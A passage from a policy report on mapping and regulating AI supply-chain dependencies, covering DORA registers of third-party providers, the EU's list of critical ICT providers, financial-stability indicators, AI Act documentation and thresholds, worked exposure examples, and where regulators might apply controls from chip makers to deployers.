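The register can still omit the developer, because banks have to list subcontractors only for critical or important functions. If this bank decides that customer service is neither, the developer and the cloud provider don't appear. The register also has entries for companies and services but none for models. Its standard list of 19 service types includes data analysis and software subscriptions but not AI models, so a subscription to a language model looks much like a subscription to a payroll program.

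Because the register lists contracts, it can also omit an open-weight model that a bank downloads for free. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) points out that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract but still expose firms to third-party risk.

Many early registers contained errors. In 2024 the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three regulators for banking, insurance and securities markets, ran a trial with about 1,000 firms. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks. Half of the others failed fewer than five, which suggests that many of the mistakes were probably small. But a single wrong identification code can make one supplier appear as two, so the market looks less concentrated than it is.

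Only the authorities see the completed registers. There is a good case for keeping them secret, because an attacker who had them all could work out which supplier to disable to disrupt the most banks. But the secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

### How regulators choose critical providers

The authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers need direct oversight. As ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains, they first collected the data from financial firms. They then assessed how critical each supplier was, together with national regulators, according to CNMV (2025), the Spanish securities regulator. Suppliers could object before the final decision. The assessment has four criteria:

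- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the financial firms that rely on it are
- how much those firms rely on it for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace

These criteria measure concentration of dependence, so a supplier can qualify with only a small share of banks' spending.

The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies:

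| Main business | Critical providers |
|---|---|
| Cloud and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG |

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) argues that other suppliers not on the list could also meet the criteria, and that regulators may instead monitor some of them through the listed companies' subcontracting.

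OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. A supplier can apply for designation itself, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

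Designating a model developer as a critical provider would give regulators a second source for the same links. Regulators can inspect critical providers and demand information from them, so they could compare the developer's customer list with the banks' registers. A bank that is on the list but has no matching register entry has probably made a mistake or bought the model through an intermediary. Regulators could already ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft which banks use AI models through their clouds, but that would miss banks that buy directly from a developer.

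Staffing limits how much of this the authorities can do. PayTechLaw puts their own team at about 30 supervisors for 19 very large companies, although national regulators also contribute staff. Jurisdiction may also limit them. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers.

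DORA also requires firms to report serious technology incidents, which can reveal links that the registers miss. If a developer's outage stops a service at 12 banks and only eight of them list the developer in their registers, four registers are incomplete. Such incidents are common enough to be useful. Suppliers and other third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). They caused about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

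### What financial authorities measure

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025. It received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most respondents collected data on AI use, usually by surveying financial firms. Few had tried to identify which uses were critical, and the Board found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

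The Board proposed indicators for each part of the problem. These are some of them, with the main obstacle to each:

| Question | Proposed indicator | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside? | Share of AI applications that third parties supply | Firms classify modified models differently |
| Which uses are critical? | Registers of critical AI services | Firms judge this for themselves |
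| How concentrated is supply? | Critical services that depend on one provider or a closely connected group | Indirect suppliers are hard to trace |
| Could firms switch? | Cost of switching and time needed | Few authorities have data |
| How much of the sector is exposed? | Share of the sector's assets held by firms that use outside AI for critical operations | Requires reliable answers about criticality |

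The first obstacle is again the attribution rule. If two banks fine-tune the same outside model, one may report it as a third-party model and the other as its own. The reported share of third-party AI then depends partly on how banks describe their work.

Surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority provide some of the best public figures. Third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in UK finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. When the surveys asked firms about their top three suppliers, the three most common suppliers of models made up 44% of all the names given, up from 18%.

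That 44% is a share of mentions, so it shows rising concentration but doesn't measure how many firms would be affected if those suppliers failed. Suppose 100 firms each name three suppliers, and every firm includes the same company. That company gets 100 of the 300 mentions, or 33%, even though every firm uses it. To measure exposure, an authority has to count the firms that use each supplier or the business those firms do.

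UK firms rated only about 16% of third-party AI uses as highly material. If those ratings were accurate, they suggest that a failure in 2024 would have been inconvenient more often than dangerous.

The Board is also concerned that similar models might make markets move together, but it admits that no direct indicators of this exist. It suggests counting the firms that use each popular model, though a shared model is only a rough guide to shared behaviour. It also cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment. The outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. An authority could use the same method to detect dependence that firms haven't reported, but it would reveal only large effects and wouldn't identify the firms.

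Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often. Annual collection is slow for a market in which a developer can rise to second place on a gateway within months, as DeepSeek did on Vercel's. More frequent surveys would cost firms and regulators more, so several authorities suggested asking only a few valuable questions. One authority that got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey attributed it to the survey's simplicity.

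A year later, in November 2026, an ECB paper again called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The paper also warned that existing surveys can't be compared directly because their definitions, questions and populations differ. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the ECB wants financial firms to map their AI and cloud dependencies and plan for switching between providers and regions.

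### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Outside finance, no comparable register exists, but four other sources could supply some of the missing data.

| Source | What it could add | Who would see it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act documentation | A model's parents and teachers | The public sees a summary, regulators and customers see more | In force, with older models exempt until August 2027 |
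| AI bill of materials | Models and datasets in a product | Customers or authorities that ask for it | Mostly voluntary |
| Verified parent field | Links between open-weight models | Everyone | No legal duty |
| Competition inquiry | Terms and value of contracts | The authority | Powers in force, used case by case |

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template for the summary has fields for the general-purpose models the developer modified and those it used to generate training data. The second field would reveal distillation, which researchers can't detect by comparing weights.

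This takes developers little effort, since they already know the answers, but the answers are hard to check. A developer that trained on a rival's outputs without permission has a reason to leave the rival's name out. Most fine-tuned models on Hugging Face also involve too little extra training to trigger the duties, and open-weight models are exempt from much of the documentation unless they pose a systemic risk.

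The Commission can now demand information from developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its enforcement powers a few weeks after a series of security incidents at AI labs, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Answers on those subjects would not reveal who uses a model, and the standard documentation doesn't list customers either.

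Documentation for high-risk applications, such as credit scoring, would be more useful for that purpose. It has to explain how the developer used other companies' pre-trained systems, which would link an application to its model. But *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed these duties. The duty to tell customers when they are using a chatbot still took effect in August 2026, but telling them that a bank uses AI doesn't identify the company that supplies it.

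### Bills of materials and verified parents

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, such as its models, datasets and software packages. The list for the veterinary app could name the exact version of the quantized model, the model's parent and the clinical notes used for fine-tuning. Two common formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already describe models and datasets. If thousands of companies used the same identifiers, an authority could combine their lists into a dependency graph.

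Programs can generate much of such a list, so the cost per product may be low. The list is only as complete as the records the programs read. A bill of materials based on manifests, for example, would omit the same links between agent frameworks that the manifests omit. A list also can't identify the weights behind an API if the provider changes them without changing the model's name.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to list at least the main software components of their products. Authorities may collect these lists to assess how much the EU depends on particular components, but they may pass on only anonymous totals, which protects companies from rivals and attackers. However, a model that a product reaches through an API may not count as one of its components, so the lists could omit the dependencies that are already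 hardest to see. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) notes that the Act's new reporting duties took effect earlier, in the third quarter of 2026.

For open-weight models, Hugging Face could fill many gaps itself. It holds the weights, so it could compare each new model with known ones at upload and label the declared parent as confirmed, contradicted or unchecked. At the rate *Spanner* reports, checking every new model in mid-2025 would have cost about $115 a day, plus the cost of searching for unknown parents. Everyone could see the results, and the records would no longer depend entirely on uploaders.

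A verified field would make careless mistakes rarer but wouldn't stop determined cheating. An uploader can rearrange or retrain a model until a simple comparison fails, and the hub can't check a parent whose weights it has never held. Wrongly labeling a model's record "contradicted" could also damage the developer's reputation, so developers would need a way to appeal.

### Contracts that competition authorities can demand

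Competition authorities can obtain figures that companies do not publish. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide details of their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the agreements required the AI developers to spend a large part of their cloud partners' investment on those partners' services. This requirement connects the investment to the purchases, a link that news records of circular financing lack.

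The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority have similar powers. Inquiries under these powers are accurate but slow, and each describes the market as it was when the companies answered. They also require a lot of work from the companies and from the lawyers and economists who read the documents, so they suit a few large contracts better than thousands of small ones.

Confidentiality rules limit how authorities can use and share the data they collect. The FTC can't publish trade secrets, and the European Commission can generally use what it collects only for the purpose of the inquiry. A financial regulator therefore can't assume it will get the contracts. The Financial Stability Board suggests that competition authorities could still share insights into market dynamics, which might be enough to show which developers depend on the same cloud provider.

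### The smallest useful record

An authority needs much less than a full register to calculate one sector's exposure to one model provider. It has to choose a function, such as checking payments for fraud, and ask every firm in the sector for the same few facts on the same date. In this example, provider P developed the open-weight model M1 and also runs it for customers.

| Firm | Payments checked per day | Model and developer | Who runs it | Tested replacement |
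|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 40 million | M1, from P | P | M2, from Q, within 2 hours |
| Bank B | 30 million | M1, from P | P, through a software company | None |
| Bank C | 20 million | M1, from P | Bank C | None |
| Bank D | 10 million | M2, from Q | Q | None |

The exposure is the affected share of the sector's activity:

Exposure = payments that depend on P and have no working replacement / all payments

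If P's service fails, Banks A and B lose their fraud checks, so exposure is 70%. It falls to 30% after two hours if Q has enough capacity for Bank A. A fault in M1 itself also affects Bank C, so exposure is 90% at first and 50% after two hours. Counting only direct contracts with P would give 40% in every case.

Each column affects the result. Without the number of payments, Bank D would count as much as Bank A, and without the name of the company that runs the model, an authority couldn't tell an outage from a fault in the weights. The bank has to have tested the replacement, because an untested plan may not work.

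The authority can check the most important entries against P's customer list and ask the software company to confirm Bank B's. It should store the table securely, since the last column shows which banks have no backup. Firms that use no AI must also answer, because their payments belong in the total. If such firms handled another 100 million payments a day and didn't reply, the authority would report that 70% of payments were initially exposed to an outage, when the true figure was 35%.

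## Using the measurements to choose points of control

An authority that knows how many payments depend on provider P still has to decide where to act. It could make P test its model, make P's cloud provider keep spare capacity, or make each bank prepare a replacement. P, its cloud provider and the banks are all possible points of control, which are places in the network where a rule or check can take effect downstream. A large share of use or a central position is a reason to consider a point, but it doesn't show that a rule would work there.

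### Six questions about a candidate

The authority has to state its aim first. A chip supplier may be a good place to slow the training of larger models, but it is a useless place to correct a misread drug abbreviation. Once the aim is clear, six questions cover most of what matters:

1. How much of the relevant activity passes through this point?
2. What could dependents switch to if it disappeared, and how fast?
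3. Can the actor there see the problem and change it?
4. Which government can give the actor orders?
5. How easily could people go around it?
6. How much harm would it do if it failed, made a mistake or abused its position?

Easy switching makes the ecosystem more resilient but rules harder to enforce. If customers can replace a supplier within a day, its failure does little harm, but customers who dislike a rule it applies can leave just as quickly. The places where a rule is hardest to avoid therefore tend to be those where a failure or an abuse of power does the most damage.

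### The removal test

The removal test shows how much depends on a node once switching is taken into account. The analyst deletes the node from the dependency graph, moves its dependents to realistic substitutes and counts what remains without a supplier:

Stranded activity at time t = activity that depended on the node − activity that substitutes can take over by time t

A substitute is realistic if it does the job, has spare capacity and will accept the customer.

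Suppose ten veterinary apps each produce 100 notes a day. They all send their requests through one gateway, which passes 400 to hosting firm A and 300 each to B and C. All three hosts keep their computers in the same data centre. If the gateway fails, the apps can connect to the hosts directly within a day. If a host fails, the gateway can redirect requests within an hour, but B and C can each take only 100 more notes a day. Moving the hosts to another data centre would take a month.

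| Node removed | Links | Daily notes stranded at once | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 13 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Host A | 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Data centre | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The gateway has by far the most links and the highest betweenness, but the data centre is the chokepoint.

The analyst has to move all the dependents at the same time. Host A handles 400 notes, 100 from each of four apps. If each app checked separately, it would find that B had room for its 100 notes and conclude that it had a backup, but B and C together can take only two of the four apps. A register in which every bank names a tested replacement could hide the same problem if they all name the same replacement.

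The news-based network that Cen and colleagues compiled can help identify candidate nodes to remove, but the test also requires data on spare capacity and switching times, which the network doesn't include.

A chokepoint may still be a poor point of control. The owner of the data centre can shut down all ten apps, but it can't read the notes or correct the model. The gateway could check every note, but the apps can bypass it.

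### From chip makers to deployers

The main kinds of actor differ in what they can see and change:

| Actor | Can see | Can change | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Buyers and quantities | New supply | Smuggling, renting, other chips |
| Cloud provider | Customers and computing used | Access to computers | Other clouds, own computers |
| Closed-model developer | Requests and answers | The model, for all customers | Other models |
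| Open-weight developer | Little after release | Later versions | Existing copies |
| Model hub | Uploads and downloads | Listings, labels, warnings | Other sites, private copies |
| Intermediary | Its own conversions | Its own copies | Other intermediaries |
| Deployer | How people use the product | Checks, settings, choice of supplier | Few, if the rule covers the activity |

Removing chip makers or their suppliers does the most damage in the removal test, since some have no substitute. These companies are a plausible point at which to limit the growth of computing power. They have little control over how people use it, because the same chip can run a medical model or help an attacker, and they can't control most chips already installed. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia, Taiwan over TSMC and the Netherlands over ASML, so a rule may need several governments to agree.

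Other governments can use their own chokepoints in return. Akimitsu describes how China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. For chip makers, the loss of supply matters more than the price. If gallium were 0.01% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold price rise would add less than 0.1% to that cost.

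A cloud provider can cut off a customer quickly and knows how much computing power each customer uses. It could therefore report unusually large training runs or check customers' identities. It usually knows much less about what the computing power is used for. Cutting off a customer by mistake could also do wide harm, since the customer may keep its website and databases on the same cloud.

The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer with one update and suspend one account without affecting the others. Its customers may also depend on it for the computing power they use to fine-tune the model, an arrangement described in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). Those customers may have to repeat the fine-tuning if they leave.

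The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of this control on release. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman warned in September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A closed-model developer could comply by no longer serving users in the EU. An open-weight developer could delete its own page, and authorities could order hosting firms to stop running the model, but nobody could recall copies already downloaded. Licence conditions don't solve this, because many derivatives carry weaker terms than their parents. A check on an open-weight model therefore has to come before release to be fully effective.

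A hub can stop new downloads and warn people about old ones. If someone found a fault in a base model, Hugging Face could use its lineage records to notify the uploader of every known derivative. The warning would miss derivatives with no recorded parent and people who keep private copies, but it would be the closest thing the ecosystem has to a car recall. However, the more people trust the hub's safety labels, the more an attacker would gain by altering them in another break-in like that of July 2026.

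Intermediaries are a good place for technical checks that take little effort. Three repackagers accounted for over a fifth of recent downloads in 2025, so if they refused to convert files in unsafe formats, many users would benefit. A ban on converting a particular model would work less well, because another account could upload the same conversion within hours.

Deployers are the companies that put AI to use, such as a bank or the veterinary company. There are far too many for one regulator to inspect, but they often see the harm first. They also find it hard to avoid a rule that covers the activity itself. For example, a rule that every bank must have a working backup for its fraud checks applies whichever model the bank uses and wherever the model's developer is. National authorities do much of this enforcement in the EU, and many started late. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026),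 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

### When a rule applies at only one level

Firms may respond to a rule by shifting work to one another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this as a game. A base developer brings its model to safety level b, and an adapter then brings it to a final level s. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety that it adds. If the firms share revenue equally, in the simplest version their profits are:

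Base developer's profit = s/2 − b²

Adapter's profit = s/2 − (s − b)²

With no rule, each firm adds 0.25, for a final level of 0.50. The table shows how different minimum levels change these results, using the same formulas and with revenue still shared equally.

| Minimum safety level | b | s | Base developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
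| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the base developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 1 for the adapter | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the base developer and 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 for the adapter makes the final product slightly less safe, even though the firms were already above that level. The rule guarantees that the adapter will reach 0.49 even if the base developer adds nothing, so the base developer saves its money and the adapter does all the work for almost no profit. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect, which means a weak rule could reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream rule backfires in every game of this kind in which both firms get part of the revenue.

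Rules at both levels double the final safety and leave both firms better off than with no rule. The firms couldn't achieve this with an informal promise, because once the base developer had reached 0.5, the adapter would earn more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the base developer worse off than if it had never agreed. A binding rule prevents the adapter from stopping there, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

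Laufer and colleagues conclude that regulating both levels is better than regulating one. The table supports this, although a strong rule for the adapter alone also brings safety to 1. Under that rule, the base developer adds just enough to keep the adapter from giving up, and the adapter makes no profit. In a real market, some adapters would probably leave.

The model also assumes that adapters can only add safety. Hopkins and colleagues tested what happens when a downstream developer can undo an upstream requirement. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Some base models also had to meet a fairness requirement, which meant treating pictures with land and water backgrounds alike. The researchers then fine-tuned the final layer of each base model under fairness requirements of varying type and strength.

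The stronger the upstream requirement was, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models lost for a given level of fairness. The upstream requirement affected this trade-off more than the downstream one did. A rule for base models can therefore make the downstream developer's job harder without guaranteeing its goal downstream. The experiment may overstate the added difficulty, since developers who retrain more than the final layer have more freedom to change the model.

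Rules at the downstream end have a different problem, because explanations become less accurate as they pass along the chain. In simulations by Hopkins and colleagues, chains with more branches also gave less accurate explanations. An applicant who followed such an explanation would have had to make a larger change to reverse a rejection than an applicant whose explanation was based on direct access to every model.

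Hopkins and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who require explanations should either limit the length and breadth of the chain or require greater accuracy from upstream firms as the chain grows. Direct access to every model would avoid the problem, but a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of requests to each model.

The EU has started upstream. It can already enforce its rules for general-purpose models, but according to 高, its rules for high-risk applications will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the model, an upstream rule alone raises safety, while a weak downstream rule alone can lower it, so starting upstream is probably better if the two can't start together.

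### What the legal thresholds count

A law also needs a test for which companies it covers. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

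A model's reach is one reason to designate it. Under the Act's Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users.

| Rule | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Training computation | How many people use or depend on the model |
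| EU reach criterion | Registered business users with access | Unregistered downloads, importance of each use, substitutes |
| EU test for modified models | Computation used for the modification | Use of the derivative, changes in its behaviour |
| US chip export controls | Mainly chip performance and destination | Use of chips already installed |

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) studies how the Commission could measure a model's reach, defined as the number of people who interact with the model directly. The paper rejects downloads because they can't show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month, and surveys because people often don't know which version they are using. It proposes that companies offering a model to many users report monthly user numbers to the regulator, which would add them up for each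 model.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that API records alone would undercount users. If 500 veterinary apps each served 5,000 vets, the company that runs the model would see 500 customers, although 2.5 million people used it. The apps could report their own users, but if only companies with more than 100,000 users had to report, none of the vets would appear in the total.

The attribution rule also affects whether a model crosses the EU's threshold for business users. A base model with 2,000 business users and 40 derivatives that each have another 300 has a reach of 2,000 if the derivatives count as separate models and 14,000 if they don't. Only the second figure is above the threshold. The Commission treats most fine-tuning as too small to create a new model, which is an argument for the higher figure.

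Even a perfect user count wouldn't measure dependence. If three large banks used a model to check most of a country's payments, the model would have only three business users. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave such critical uses aside because they are concerned with biases that do little harm in one conversation but could influence society when millions of people use the same model. A user count suits that concern, but a regulator concerned about a payments outage needs the removal test.

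Under the Commission's guidelines on the Act, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this level. When one does, the modifier usually has to document only the changes. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that come with that status.

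Because the threshold is a proportion of the parent model's training compute, the same fine-tuning can make a developer a provider with one parent but not with another. Fine-tuning that takes 4 × 10²³ operations makes the developer a provider if the parent took 10²⁴ operations to train (40%), but not if it took 10²⁵ (4%). Developers can therefore modify the largest models the most without becoming providers, although regulators worry most about the misuse of those models.

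This threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't track risk or use. A short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Quantization needs little or no training, so an intermediary with a sixth of all downloads could stay far below the threshold. Another study in the same collection as Röttger and colleagues' proposes a framework based on changes in a model's behaviour. That would track risk more closely, but someone would have to test the derivatives.

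The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes its powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

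US export controls act much further upstream. Since 2022 the United States has used performance thresholds to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, though Nvidia was still shipping accelerators there in the first half of 2026. A performance threshold is easy to check before a sale, but on its own it doesn't limit how many weaker chips a buyer collects or how much computing power the buyer rents abroad.

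Members of the US Congress have also proposed controls on model developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which was law in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, when a check can still stop an open-weight model from spreading. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see much more than an outside regulator. These powers address the danger of a model itself, so a regulator would still need other information to learn which products depend on it.

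### Whether to use concentration or reduce it

Some researchers want governments to regulate AI through its most concentrated layers. Sastry and colleagues favor regulating through computing power, partly because it has few producers. According to Akimitsu, they also argue that authorities can detect computing power, measure it and deny people access to it.

Others see the concentration itself as the danger, because it gives companies and governments power. Regulation might add to this power. Nvidia, for example, sells chips both to xAI, in which it has invested, and to xAI's rivals. If a rule made Nvidia decide which customers were safe, it could favor xAI.

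The best reply from those who would regulate through concentrated suppliers is that the concentration exists whether or not regulators use it. Nobody can build a rival to ASML in a year or two, so the realistic choice for now is whether to impose public duties on a company that will be powerful either way. Adding suppliers could also make some risks worse, because a buyer refused by nine makers of the most advanced chips could still buy from a tenth.

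Those who would reduce concentration can best reply that a government that relies on a chokepoint has a reason to keep it. The company that controls the chokepoint can then resist competition policy by arguing that safety checks depend on its position. The checks may also stop working when people rely on them most, because customers who fear losing access look for alternatives. The growth of Chinese chip suppliers in their home market may be an example. China's industrial policy probably contributed, but US restrictions gave buyers another reason to switch.

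Governments can change some of this concentration if they are willing to pay. Akimitsu finds that China holds 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt, so the concentration comes from where companies built refineries, not from where the ore is. Private companies may hesitate to build new refineries because an established refiner can cut its prices until they fail. Subsidies or guaranteed orders may therefore be necessary.

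The two sides conflict less if governments consider the number of suppliers separately from the number of legal systems those suppliers answer to. The three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, for example, answer to only two governments, South Korea and the United States. Those governments could apply the same rule to all three companies, and supply wouldn't depend on any one company's cooperation or survival if the others had spare capacity. They have none now, but paying them to keep some in reserve would make the layer more resilient without making the rule easier to avoid.

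A shared rule wouldn't satisfy people who mainly fear government power, since it would cover every supplier a buyer could turn to. Lawmakers could limit that power with published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date. Critics can reply that a later government could repeal those limits but couldn't easily get rid of a supplier in a country it doesn't control. But such a supplier could also sell to the buyers the rule was meant to stop.
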